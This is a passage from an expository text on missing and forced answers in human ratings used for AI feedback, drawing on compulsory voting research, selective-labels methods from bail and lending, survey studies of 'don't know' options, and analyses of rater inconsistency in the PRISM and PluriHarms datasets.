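| Not missing at random | Raters skip outputs that seem wrong in a way they can't identify | Collect more data or make an assumption |

Ratings that are "missing at random" can follow a strong pattern, despite the name, but the recorded data explain that pattern. A statistician fits a model by finding the parameters θ that make the data most probable. With gaps, that means adding up P(R | X) × P(X | θ) over every value the missing ratings could have had, where X is the complete data and R marks which ratings are missing. If the gaps depend only on recorded data, the first factor is the same for all those values and doesn't involve θ, so the statistician can drop it and fit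 the model to the recorded ratings alone. If the gaps depend on the missing ratings, dropping that factor biases the result. The recorded data usually can't show which case applies, because checking would require the missing ratings.

### Missing voters

In *Unequal Participation*, a 1996 address to the American Political Science Association, Lijphart argued that low turnout means unequal turnout. Poorer citizens vote less, so they have less influence. Compulsory voting is the obvious remedy if it brings in the missing voters, and international comparisons suggest it usually does. A research review by Singh (2024) reports that under compulsory voting, turnout is up to 18.5 points higher where countries enforce penalties and up to 10 points higher where they don't, and the gap between richer and poorer voters tends to be smaller.

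The best-known evidence that missing voters can change an election result comes from Australia. Its states introduced compulsory voting at different times, which allowed Anthony Fowler to compare states with and without it in a 2013 study. He found that wealthier citizens had voted more than working-class ones under the voluntary system, and that compulsion raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points.

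A shift that large implies that new voters had very different preferences from existing voters. If turnout rose from 65% to 89%, new voters cast 27% of the ballots. To raise Labor's vote share by 7 to 10 points, their support for Labor would have had to be 26 to 37 points higher than existing voters' support. The Swiss referendum results in *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* also moved to the left.

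Hoffman, León and Lombardi studied compulsory voting in Austria, where the nine states changed their rules at different times, using state and national elections from 1949 to 2010. Compulsory voting with weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 points, but they found no effect on election results or government spending. The laws mainly affected people with no party loyalty, little interest in politics and little information. Their absence had made the electorate less representative in some ways, but apparently not in its party preferences. A small effect would also be hard to detect. If turnout rose from 80% to 90%, new voters would cast a ninth of the ballots, so even a 10-point difference in their preferences would move the result by only 1.1 points.

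When comparing Australia and Austria, a designer should look at whether the missing people would have answered differently from those who took part. The missing people's age, income or interest in the task matters only if it is related to their answers.

### A mandate that widened the gap

Compulsory voting can also make turnout less equal. In *Compulsory Voting Can Increase Political Inequality*, Cepaluni and Hidalgo used Brazil's register of more than 140 million voters, which records each person's date of birth, education and whether they voted in the 2012 local elections. Like the age-limit studies in earlier sections, they compared people just below and just above 18, when voting becomes compulsory, and 70, when the requirement ends.

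| Age limit | Everyone | Completed primary school | Did not complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.4 points | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 18 | 11.7 points | 14.4 points | 5.7 points |

The table shows how much compulsory voting raised turnout. Around age 70, about 81% of both education groups would vote without compulsion. With it, 13% of the more educated and 16% of the less educated still did not vote, so compulsion created a gap where there had been almost none. The estimates for 18-year-olds are less certain because compulsion also makes young people register, so Cepaluni and Hidalgo had to use a household survey to estimate how many had not registered.

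They attribute the gap to the penalties. The fine was only about $1.60, but people who didn't pay it couldn't get a passport, take a civil service exam, enroll at a public university or borrow from a state bank. In a national survey of 1,230 people, only about 15% had used any of the affected services in the previous three years. More educated people used them more, so they had more to lose by not voting.

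The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every country. According to Singh, Peru has similar penalties, yet researchers there did not find that larger fines had more effect on richer or more educated people. In Argentina, compulsion had a bigger effect on people of lower status. Cepaluni and Hidalgo warn that their result doesn't show what would happen if Brazil ended compulsory voting. Parties might then concentrate on getting wealthier supporters to the polls, which could widen the gap again.

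A penalty for skipping items can be just as selective. If raters who skip too many items lose access to a platform's better-paid tasks, full-time raters will answer more, but a student who rates for an hour a month has no reason to change. The platform collects more answers, but a larger share of them comes from full-time raters, which is a problem if they were already overrepresented.

Getting people to take part doesn't guarantee that they give an answer. Singh reports that in Peru, a large majority of those whom higher fines brought to the polls seem to have cast invalid ballots, which left their choices out of the count.

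### A thousand outputs, some of them skipped

Skipped items can mislead a developer even when every rater takes part and every recorded judgment is correct. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of 1,000 outputs are faulty. Raters may abstain, and they judge all the easy outputs but only a quarter of the hard ones.

| Kind of output | Total | Actually faulty | Judged | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
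| Plain | 800 | 40 | 800 | 40 |
| Hard | 200 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 850 | 50 |

The raters judge 850 of 1,000 outputs without error and find 50 faulty, a rate of 5.9%. Of the 150 they skip, another 50 are faulty, so the true rate is 10%.

Now suppose the developer removes the "unsure" button and the raters flip a coin for each of those 150 outputs. They mark about 75 as faulty, which brings the total to 125 and the estimated rate to 12.5%. This estimate is too high, whereas the one made when raters could abstain freely was too low.

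| Treatment of the 150 skipped outputs | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|
| Record them as sound | 5.0% |
| Leave them out | 5.9% |
| Assume they resemble the hard outputs that raters judged | 8.0% |
| Force a coin flip on each | 12.5% |
| True rate | 10.0% |

The forced estimate happens to be closer to the truth, but the coin flips contain no information about the outputs. The estimate would average 12.5% whether none or all of the skipped outputs were faulty. If fewer than 42 of the 150 were faulty, leaving them out would have been more accurate. The flips also don't help find individual faults, since only about 25 of the 75 outputs marked faulty are faulty, the same proportion as among the 150. If the reluctant raters were instead right 80% of the time, they would mark about 60 outputs as faulty, 40 of them correctly, and the estimate would fall to 11%.

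If the log records which outputs are hard, the developer can estimate the fault rate more accurately than by leaving out the skipped outputs. Raters found faults in 20% of the hard outputs they judged. Applying that rate to all 200 hard outputs gives 40 faults, and adding the 40 faults in plain outputs gives an overall rate of 8%. This estimate is still too low because raters didn't skip hard outputs at random. They judged the easier ones, and the fault rate was 33% among those they skipped.

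If the developer assumes nothing about the skipped outputs, anywhere from none to all of them could be faulty, so the developer can conclude only that the true rate is between 5% and 20%.

Recording skipped outputs as sound gives the lowest estimate of all, and a monitoring tool does this automatically if it counts only outputs that raters flag. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the same practice in medicine, where datasets often label untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women, which would preserve the bias. Chang and Wiens instead use a model to estimate each untested patient's chance of being ill, then retrain it on those estimates, accounting for each patient's chance of being tested. They note that the method can't learn from patients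 who had no chance of being tested, because no comparable patient has a result.

### Songs people chose and songs they were given

Music ratings allow a rare direct comparison between voluntary and assigned judgments. Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, could rate the song that was playing from one to five. In August and September 2006, Marlin and colleagues asked users to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Participants could listen to a 30-second clip of each song before rating it. The main analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs while using the service normally.

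People gave high ratings many times less often to songs they were assigned than to songs they had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, someone was assigned a song they had already rated, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference was not simply due to participants becoming stricter.

Marlin and colleagues compared the two sets to estimate how likely listeners were to rate a song voluntarily, depending on what they thought of it. They had also asked listeners how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about.

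| Listener's opinion | Chance of a voluntary rating | Listeners who said they rated such songs "very often" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hate) | 1.4% | 78% |
| 2 (don't like) | 1.1% | 64% |
| 3 (neutral) | 2.7% | 37% |
| 4 (like) | 6.3% | 73% |
| 5 (love) | 22.5% | 94% |

Listeners were about 16 times as likely to rate a song they loved as one they hated. If listeners' opinions of a song were split evenly among the five scores, its true average would be 3.0, but its voluntary ratings would average about 4.4.

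The last column suggests instead that people rate what they hate almost as readily as what they love. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that rating was the listeners' only way to influence what LaunchCast played, so they had good reason to rate songs they felt strongly about and little reason to rate the rest. The two columns probably differ because the survey asked about songs people had heard. LaunchCast used earlier ratings to choose songs, so listeners seldom heard the ones they would have hated. Ratings were therefore missing both for songs people heard but didn't bother to rate and for songs they never heard. An "answer required" rule would fix only the first problem. It would have the same limit with chatbot users, who can rate only the answers to their own questions.

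Models trained on the voluntary ratings inherited the bias. Marlin and colleagues trained a model on about 218,000 of them and tested it on 50,000 assigned ratings. Its predictions were off by 1.21 points on average when it ignored why ratings were missing, and by 0.71 when it used the estimated chances in the table. Those chances came from about 4,000 assigned ratings, ten from each of 400 other listeners, together with those listeners' earlier voluntary ratings. These were enough to correct a far larger voluntary dataset. The model did much less well when it had to adjust the chances itself, because it treated nearly all the missing ratings as twos.

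Marlin and Zemel (2009) show in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* that a developer could easily miss the problem. They tested several models on songs that people had chosen to rate and on songs assigned to them. A model that ignored the missing ratings predicted the chosen songs' ratings better than the two models that accounted for them, but both of those models did much better on the assigned songs. A developer who tests only on voluntary ratings would therefore pick the wrong model. Marlin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people submit only five-star ratings. A model trained on these ratings predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on the test data, even if every unrated item deserves one star. YouTube was close to this case, since about 90% of its ratings were the maximum.

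Assigning songs worked well because nearly anyone can say whether they like a song after hearing 30 seconds, so it collected opinions that listeners already had but hadn't recorded. In the example with 1,000 outputs, raters skipped items because they couldn't judge them, so assigning those items would have produced guesses. The case for requiring judgments is therefore much stronger when people have an answer but no reason to give it.

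### What a bail decision hides

A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether the defendant would return for trial or commit another crime only if the judge releases them. This is the standard example of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives two more examples: a bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, and an employer only learns how well people work if it hires them.

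The problem is hard to correct because judges see things that the data don't record. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases 60 who seem reliable, perhaps because their families came to court, and jails the other 40. Of those released, 6 miss their trial or reoffend, so an algorithm trained on their outcomes would predict a 10% failure rate for people with this record. If 16 of the 40 in jail would also have failed, releasing all 100 would lead to 22 failures instead of the predicted 10. Adjusting for age or criminal record can't help, because the 100 defendants don't differ in any recorded way.

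### Lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more people than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge's cases then provide outcomes for the kinds of people a strict judge would have jailed.

To test an algorithm, the researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released and have the algorithm jail those it ranks riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They call this *contraction*. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100, and 12 of those 70 fail. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and jails the top 20. If 8 of the remaining 70 fail, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. No outcomes have to be guessed, because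 the lenient judge released all 70 and their outcomes are on record.

The method can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter. It can't show what would have happened to the 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed, so it can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge. It also depends on cases being assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge got the easier cases, the algorithm would look better than it is. Chen and colleagues report that researchers used contraction to show that algorithms could outperform some judges, and that others later applied it to immigration detention.

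### What several decision-makers can reveal

Later work treats the choice of decision-maker as an *instrument*, meaning that it affects whether a label exists but is otherwise unrelated to what the label would be. For example, being assigned to a lenient judge affects whether a defendant goes free, but not what kind of person the defendant is. Chen and colleagues use this to work out when the data determine the true rate exactly and when they only narrow it down.

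The same idea works for rating teams. Suppose that team P produced the judgments in the earlier example, and that team Q receives another 1,000 outputs with the same mix. Q is more willing to judge hard outputs. It judges 150 of the 200 and finds 40 faults, while P judged 50 and found 10. The formula divides the difference in faults found by the difference in outputs judged:

estimated fault rate = (40 − 10) / (150 − 50) = 30%

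This is correct for the hard outputs, of which 60 in 200 are faulty. Adding the 40 plain faults gives the correct overall rate of 10%. With more than two decision-makers, the formula becomes Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z), where Z identifies the decision-maker, D is 1 if a label exists and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the label is "faulty".

The estimate is right only because the 100 extra outputs that Q judged have the same fault rate as hard outputs in general. If only 20 of them had been faulty, the formula would have given 20% for hard outputs and 8% overall. If the log didn't separate plain outputs from hard ones, the calculation would give 30% for all 1,000 outputs, three times the true rate, because all the extra outputs were hard.

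Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct if and only if, among cases with the same recorded data, those on which decision-makers differ in their willingness are on average as risky as the others. This is true, for example, if the data include everything that predicts the outcome, or if the hidden facts that influence decisions are unrelated to those that influence outcomes. They consider such conditions too strong for many real cases. Raters probably violate them often, since the outputs on which they differ in willingness tend to be the difficult ones.

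Without that condition, results from several decision-makers can still narrow the range of possible answers. Economists call this *partial identification*. Each team's results give a lower limit on the fault rate, if everything it skipped was sound, and an upper limit, if everything it skipped was faulty. Since all teams received the same mix of outputs, the true rate must lie within every team's range.

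| Team | Outputs judged | Faults found | Possible fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 850 | 50 | 5% to 20% |
| Q | 950 | 80 | 8% to 13% |
| R | 700 | 90 | 9% to 39% |
| All three together | | | 9% to 13% |

Team R skips many outputs that look fine, so its judgments alone give a very wide range for the fault rate. But it also finds the most faults, which raises the lower limit. A designer who kept only the team with the highest coverage would lose that information. Chen and colleagues show that limits of this kind can't be narrowed further without more assumptions, because every rate between them is consistent with the data.

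They also developed a way to train a model using either the exact formula or the limits. With the limits, training minimizes the worst error consistent with the data. They tested both versions on 10,459 loan records with known outcomes, simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of loans the officers rejected. Correcting only for recorded differences between applicants did about as well as making no correction. The version based on limits did better, especially when unrecorded facts strongly influenced the decisions. It even beat the exact version when the condition for exactness held, possibly because the exact formula divides one estimate by another and so is less stable.

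Other recent research, like contraction, is about evaluating systems rather than training them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, reviews new methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested in criminal justice, which evaluate a system with data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider whether an algorithm could be more accurate without being less fair to one of two groups. The data determine the best available tradeoffs exactly if outcomes are missing at random, and otherwise only set limits on them. Those limits can still be enough to act on. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, whenever the data show that the current algorithm is not among the best available, the paper constructs a replacement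 that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Similarly, a developer who would withdraw a model at any fault rate above 7% can decide to do so knowing only that the rate is between 9% and 13%.

### Which assumptions hold for raters

| Assumption | Bail judges | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision-maker gets a similar mix of cases | Holds if courts assign cases at random | Holds if the platform assigns items at random, fails if raters pick from a list |
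| Some decision-makers leave fewer gaps than others | Some judges release more people | Some raters abstain less |
| Every kind of case has some chance of a label | Fails if no judge releases people on certain charges | Fails if every rater skips certain topics |
| The label doesn't depend on who decided | A missed court date is a matter of record | Roughly true of checkable faults, but not of opinions |

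The platform can satisfy the first assumption more easily than most courts can, because it controls which items each rater judges. If raters choose items from a list, the platform can't tell whether a rater who finds more faults has stricter standards or chose worse items. The platform should also record which items each rater saw and skipped, because abstentions don't appear in a log of completed ratings.

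The last assumption is the most doubtful for raters, because their abstentions withhold opinions, whereas a bail judge's decision hides an outcome. A missed trial is recorded the same way whether a lenient or a strict judge released the defendant, but two raters can disagree about whether a joke is offensive without either being mistaken. If team R found 90 faults because its members object to more things, the lower limit of 9% describes R's standards and not the outputs. Checking the teams on shared gold questions would help with factual errors, but matters of taste have no correct answer to check against.

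A reviewer who approves or blocks a chatbot's answers before users see them is in the same position as a bail judge, because users can complain only about the answers the reviewer approves. If reviewers get answers at random and some approve more than others, a developer could use contraction to compare an AI judge with the stricter reviewers. The developer would take the answers that the most lenient reviewer approved, have the AI judge block the ones it rates riskiest, and count the complaints about the rest.

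Ordinary abstention is easier to repair when the question is factual. A pharmacist can still judge an answer about ibuprofen that a rater skipped, whereas nobody can go back and release a defendant to see what would have happened. The developer can have experts check a random sample of the skipped items, which a later section covers. An expert can't supply a missing answer about someone else's preferences, so the developer has to persuade that person to respond or find others who are likely to agree with them.

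Skipping an output also means something different from refusing to release a defendant. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal to fill in missing outcomes by assuming that cases many decision-makers consistently reject would have turned out badly. This is reasonable if experienced judges all refuse to release someone, but raters who all skip an output haven't rejected it. The output may be faulty, too technical for them, or equally good by several standards. And while a jailed defendant, if released, would have either returned for trial or not, a rater who presses "unsure" may have no opinion at all. In that case the cell should stay empty, because a forced answer would record something the rater doesn't believe.

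## Whether a forced answer reports a real opinion

A forced guess looks the same in the data as a real opinion, and on questions of value there is no correct answer to compare it with. But researchers can ask the same person again and see whether the answer changes.

### The same question three times

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers that a group of Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65 people in 100 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin tosses would have produced 50. Converse explained this with a model of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answers at random each time. The random answers are called non-attitudes. If 30 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and 70 toss a coin, 65 will give the same answer twice (the 30, plus half of the 70).

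The third interview provides a test of the model. If the model is right, the 35 people who changed sides were all answering at random, so half of them should repeat their new answer. The 65 who didn't change sides are 30 people with opinions and 35 who answered at random and happened to repeat themselves, so about 73% of them should give the same answer a third time. Converse's model predicted the answers almost perfectly on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. It fit the answers to other questions less closely, and a few people seemed to have really changed their minds.

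*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to dispute the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argued that a person can have an attitude and still answer differently from one interview to the next.

Converse's test can't rule out that nobody answers at random and everyone has a mild preference, giving the answer they prefer about 77% of the time. In that case, 65% of people would still give the same answer in two interviews. In a third, half of those who had switched would keep their new answer and 73% of the others would repeat theirs, as in Converse's model. Ten interviews would distinguish the two explanations, because 30% of people would give the same answer every time if Converse is right, but only about 8% would if everyone has a mild preference. The difference is large for someone training a reward model, because a random label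 carries no information about the rater's preference, whereas a rater with a mild preference chooses the preferred answer over 50 percentage points more often than the other.

Psychologists add that people often form an opinion while answering, based on whichever of several relevant considerations comes to mind. Wording can affect which one does, so a treatment with a "90% survival rate" attracts more support than one with a "10% mortality rate". People can also misread a question, and may misread it the same way every time.

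| What produces the answer | Same question, asked again | Same question in other words |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Changes at random | Changes at random |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Changes with what comes to mind | Often follows the wording |
| Weak opinion | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Misread question | Often the same | May change if the new wording is clearer |

### Whether to offer "don't know"

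If many answers are non-attitudes, the obvious remedy is to let people say "don't know". Opponents argue that this option invites *satisficing*, or doing just enough to get by. Someone who could form or recall an opinion with a little thought may choose "don't know" to save effort.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested both views with nine experiments in three household surveys, reported in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). Only some respondents could choose a no-opinion option. They chose it more often if they had little education, answered secretly instead of aloud, reached the question late in the survey, or put little effort into answering. That pattern suggests satisficing, although less educated people may also have fewer opinions to report.

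If leaving out a "no opinion" option makes people guess, their answers should become less stable over time and respond less to meaningful changes in the question. Krosnick and colleagues found no such decline in answer quality, and concluded that offering the option may keep researchers from collecting some real opinions. Many survey organizations now leave it out.

A test of stability could still miss a moderate number of guesses. Suppose 80% of respondents have opinions and repeat their answer 80% of the time, while the other 20% choose between two answers at random. The overall repeat rate falls only from 80% to 74%, and detecting that difference reliably takes nearly 800 people in each group, all interviewed twice. Nine experiments make it less likely that guessing went undetected, but they don't rule that out for questions that few people have thought about.

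Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), returned to the dispute with an online experiment on 4,810 Americans. They asked participants whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies, and showed a "don't know" option to a randomly chosen half. Both groups could skip any question. Participants without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. Those with it chose "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, about 15% of the time. Letting people skip a question is therefore no substitute for listing a "don't know" option, which fits the laboratory elections in which a nil box on the ballot reduced guessing.

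The share of people who chose "don't know" varied with the topic, from roughly 6% to 13% on six of the questions to 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the federal estate tax. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three questions with the formats swapped, so that people who had been able to say "don't know" now had to choose. One participant wrote to complain that the second answer on the estate tax was "forced and therefore invalid".

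Without a "don't know" option, 67.3% of participants supported the average policy, compared with 58.8% of those given the option. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the 8.5-point difference came from the 15% who would have said "don't know", so about 57% of their forced answers were in favor. That is closer to the 50% expected from random answers than to the 69% support among people who answered willingly. A little over a third of the reluctant participants might have had opinions like everyone else's while the rest answered at random, or all of them might have had weaker opinions. They might also have had opinions as real as anyone's but been more evenly divided. The estimate has a margin of error of several points, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

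Because forced answers were a small share of the total, they hardly affected the overall balance of opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, offering "don't know" moved support by about 1 point on average, which was not statistically significant. The effects were larger among the 18% of participants who got at most one of five political knowledge questions right. In this group, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax when "don't know" was offered, compared with almost half when it wasn't. Removing the option also brought support 7 points closer to an even split on abortion and nearly 6 points closer on an infrastructure bill. Three of the eight questions showed no shift toward an even split.

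Even the estate tax result doesn't show that people guessed at random. If half of this group would have said "don't know", random guesses would have raised support for keeping the tax from 39% to about 45%. Reaching 49% would require 59% of the forced answers to favor keeping it. The estimate is imprecise, so the difference may be due to chance, or people without an opinion may follow some cue in the question.

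Forced answers can also distort comparisons between groups. On abortion and infrastructure, offering a "don't know" option changed whether the least informed participants seemed more or less supportive than the best informed. A developer who compares novices with experts on a forced-choice form could likewise see a difference in values when the novices are mostly guessing.

Participants who could say "don't know" were also more confident in the opinions they gave, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax, as one would expect if the option mainly removes doubtful answers. Krosnick's explanation is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it. Both explanations are probably right about some people. Among better-informed participants, the balance of opinion was nearly the same with and without the option, so those among them who chose "don't know" may have had ordinary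 opinions that they didn't bother to report.

### Pressing people who say they don't know

With factual questions, researchers can estimate how many people who say "don't know" do know the answer. Suppose 30 people say "don't know" to a question with three possible answers, and an interviewer then asks each for a best guess. If all of them guess at random, about 10 should be correct. If 12 are correct, about 3 people knew the answer, because 3 plus a third of the remaining 27 makes 12.

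In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock reported a related experiment, which randomly varied whether the wording of two national surveys of political knowledge encouraged or discouraged "don't know". On multiple-choice questions, discouraging it produced many more correct answers, but lucky guessing would account for most of the increase. On open questions, where guessing hardly helps, the increase was real but small. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2008) reported that people who first said "don't know" did not do statistically better than chance when pressed for a best guess.

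*Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, which cites both studies, estimates that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know". If 60 raters in 100 know the answer to a yes-or-no question, about 2 of them would mark "don't know" along with the 40 who don't know. If forced to answer, those 42 would be right about 52% of the time, which is below the break-even accuracy in every earlier example.

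*Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* (2021) replicated Luskin and Bullock's result on two online survey platforms, but found that workers on Mechanical Turk did hide knowledge behind "don't know". It suggests that attention checks and other quality controls have taught these workers to avoid mistakes. Many raters work under similar controls, so an "unsure" from them may hide a usable judgment more often than a "don't know" from a member of the public.

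These experiments measure knowledge, so they apply best to raters who check code or medical facts. A "don't know" about an opinion can have other causes, as in the ibuprofen example. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* cites a 1997 list of causes by Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar that also includes confusion about the question or the points on the scale. Pressing someone with mixed feelings may bring out a real preference, but no answer key can confirm it.

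The abstention rate on a question also helps predict how confident the people who do answer are. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation between questions in the others' confidence. If rating tasks behave similarly, a developer should put less trust in the labels for a pair that many raters skipped. A forced-choice form doesn't let raters skip, so the developer doesn't get this information.

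### Repeated ratings of AI outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues brought Converse's question to human feedback for AI. They propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a stable preference:

- **Time:** whether the rater gives the same item a similar rating later
- **Wording:** whether equivalent items in different words get similar ratings
- **Order:** whether the choice stays the same when two answers swap places
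- **Related items:** whether the rater takes a coherent position across items about the same value

The researchers count two ratings on a 100-point scale as consistent if they differ by no more than 15 points. They looked for violations in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was.

In their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points differently. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four kinds, with a different remedy for each.

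| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A stock reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
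| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, allowing for differences between raters |

The sorting depends heavily on what the conversation was about. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. The data therefore can't confirm that such content produces non-attitudes. A rater might also give the same greeting a different score because another model's greeting was better or worse that day. Since the 44 cases include only ratings that changed, they don't show how often people rate an identical answer consistently.

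The typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, but much of this is probably ordinary preference for one answer over another. The matching compared only the prompts, and PRISM participants usually rated several models' answers to the same opening prompt. A rater who gave a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 would therefore count as inconsistent. In a smaller set of 136 conflicting pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers.

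PluriHarms tested whether wording changed people's ratings, using three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, such as two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Of 281 paired ratings, 71% differed by at most 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of paired ratings for the reactor prompts, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

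Some of the variation in ratings may not be due to wording. PluriHarms raters never saw an identical prompt twice, so nobody knows how much their ratings would have varied if the wording had stayed the same. The reactor prompts also may not be equivalent. As a group, raters scored the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" 15 points higher, and some may have had a reason to find it worse.

In each of four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower in 8% of 392 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is probably a non-attitude, but acknowledge that the person may have misunderstood the scale.

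### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's main result is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

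inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance for a random set of prompts

The random set contains the same number of prompts, drawn from everything that person rated. A value near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme are as scattered as their ratings in general. Most raters scored below 1.

Both headline figures overstate the effect of removing people. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, which judged prompts less harmful. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

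Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the consistent half of the raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts, 17 is about 11%. The published 18.6% seems to add the two counts together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Some verdicts would also flip by chance, because the panels are small and opinion on some prompts is close. A comparison with a randomly chosen half of the raters would show how many, but the paper doesn't include one.

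A high inconsistency score doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is unreliable. Two PluriHarms prompts ask which household objects people use to injure themselves, and one adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. In their wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to judge that version less harmful. But a rater who does so gets a higher inconsistency score than one who gives 90 to every mention of self-injury, because their ratings vary more within the theme. The second rater also has a higher average, which could explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating. Dividing raters into "consistent" and "inconsistent" halves may therefore separate many people who judge by topic from many who read the details.

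The filter doesn't seem to single out a demographic group. Race, sex, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among 97 raters. But the filter removes lenient raters more than strict ones. If their leniency is a considered view, excluding them creates the same bias as excluding any other group of raters.

Removing inconsistent raters can also remove real ambivalence. Suppose 40 raters in 100 have firm preferences, 30 for answer A and 10 for answer B. The other 60 see good reasons on both sides and choose A 40% of the time. Together the raters choose A 54% of the time, but if the developer keeps only those who never change their answer, that rises to 75%, and the data would show a clear preference in a group that is almost evenly divided. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable and want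 to exclude only answers with no preference behind them, but a single measure of inconsistency can't distinguish a weak preference from none.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a rating is sound, either. Someone who always chooses the longer answer is consistent, and so is someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designer meant "supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues say that detecting this kind of misreading requires interviews or comparisons between groups.

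Repeating some items is still a cheap way to check for guessing. One proposal is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and to use at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In its example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget. With 20 repeated two-way choices, a developer could flag anyone who matches their earlier answer fewer than 14 times. That would miss about 6% of raters who guess at random on every item, and wrongly flag about 9% of those who give the same answer 80% of the time. The check can identify people who guess on everything, but not which answers a mostly careful rater guessed.

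An "unsure" option could identify individual guesses if raters used it honestly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering one without penalty, but they did not test this. Everyone in their analysis had to give a rating, so the results can't show whether raters who gave unstable ratings would have chosen "unsure". Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment supports listing the option openly, and the Mechanical Turk result suggests that workers who fear mistakes will use it too often. Neither study involved ratings of AI outputs.

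A direct test would randomly assign raters to a form with or without an "unsure" option, then repeat the items two weeks later. It would also ask everyone who chose "unsure" for a best guess. If those guesses matched the same person's later guesses only half the time on evenly balanced pairs, forcing an answer would add little but noise. If they matched much more often, the raters would have either a preference worth recording or a habit such as choosing the longer answer. Pairs of answers of equal length could help distinguish the two. Developers can run a similar comparison on language models more cheaply, by adding or removing an "Unknown" option.

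## How AI judges behave with and without an option to abstain

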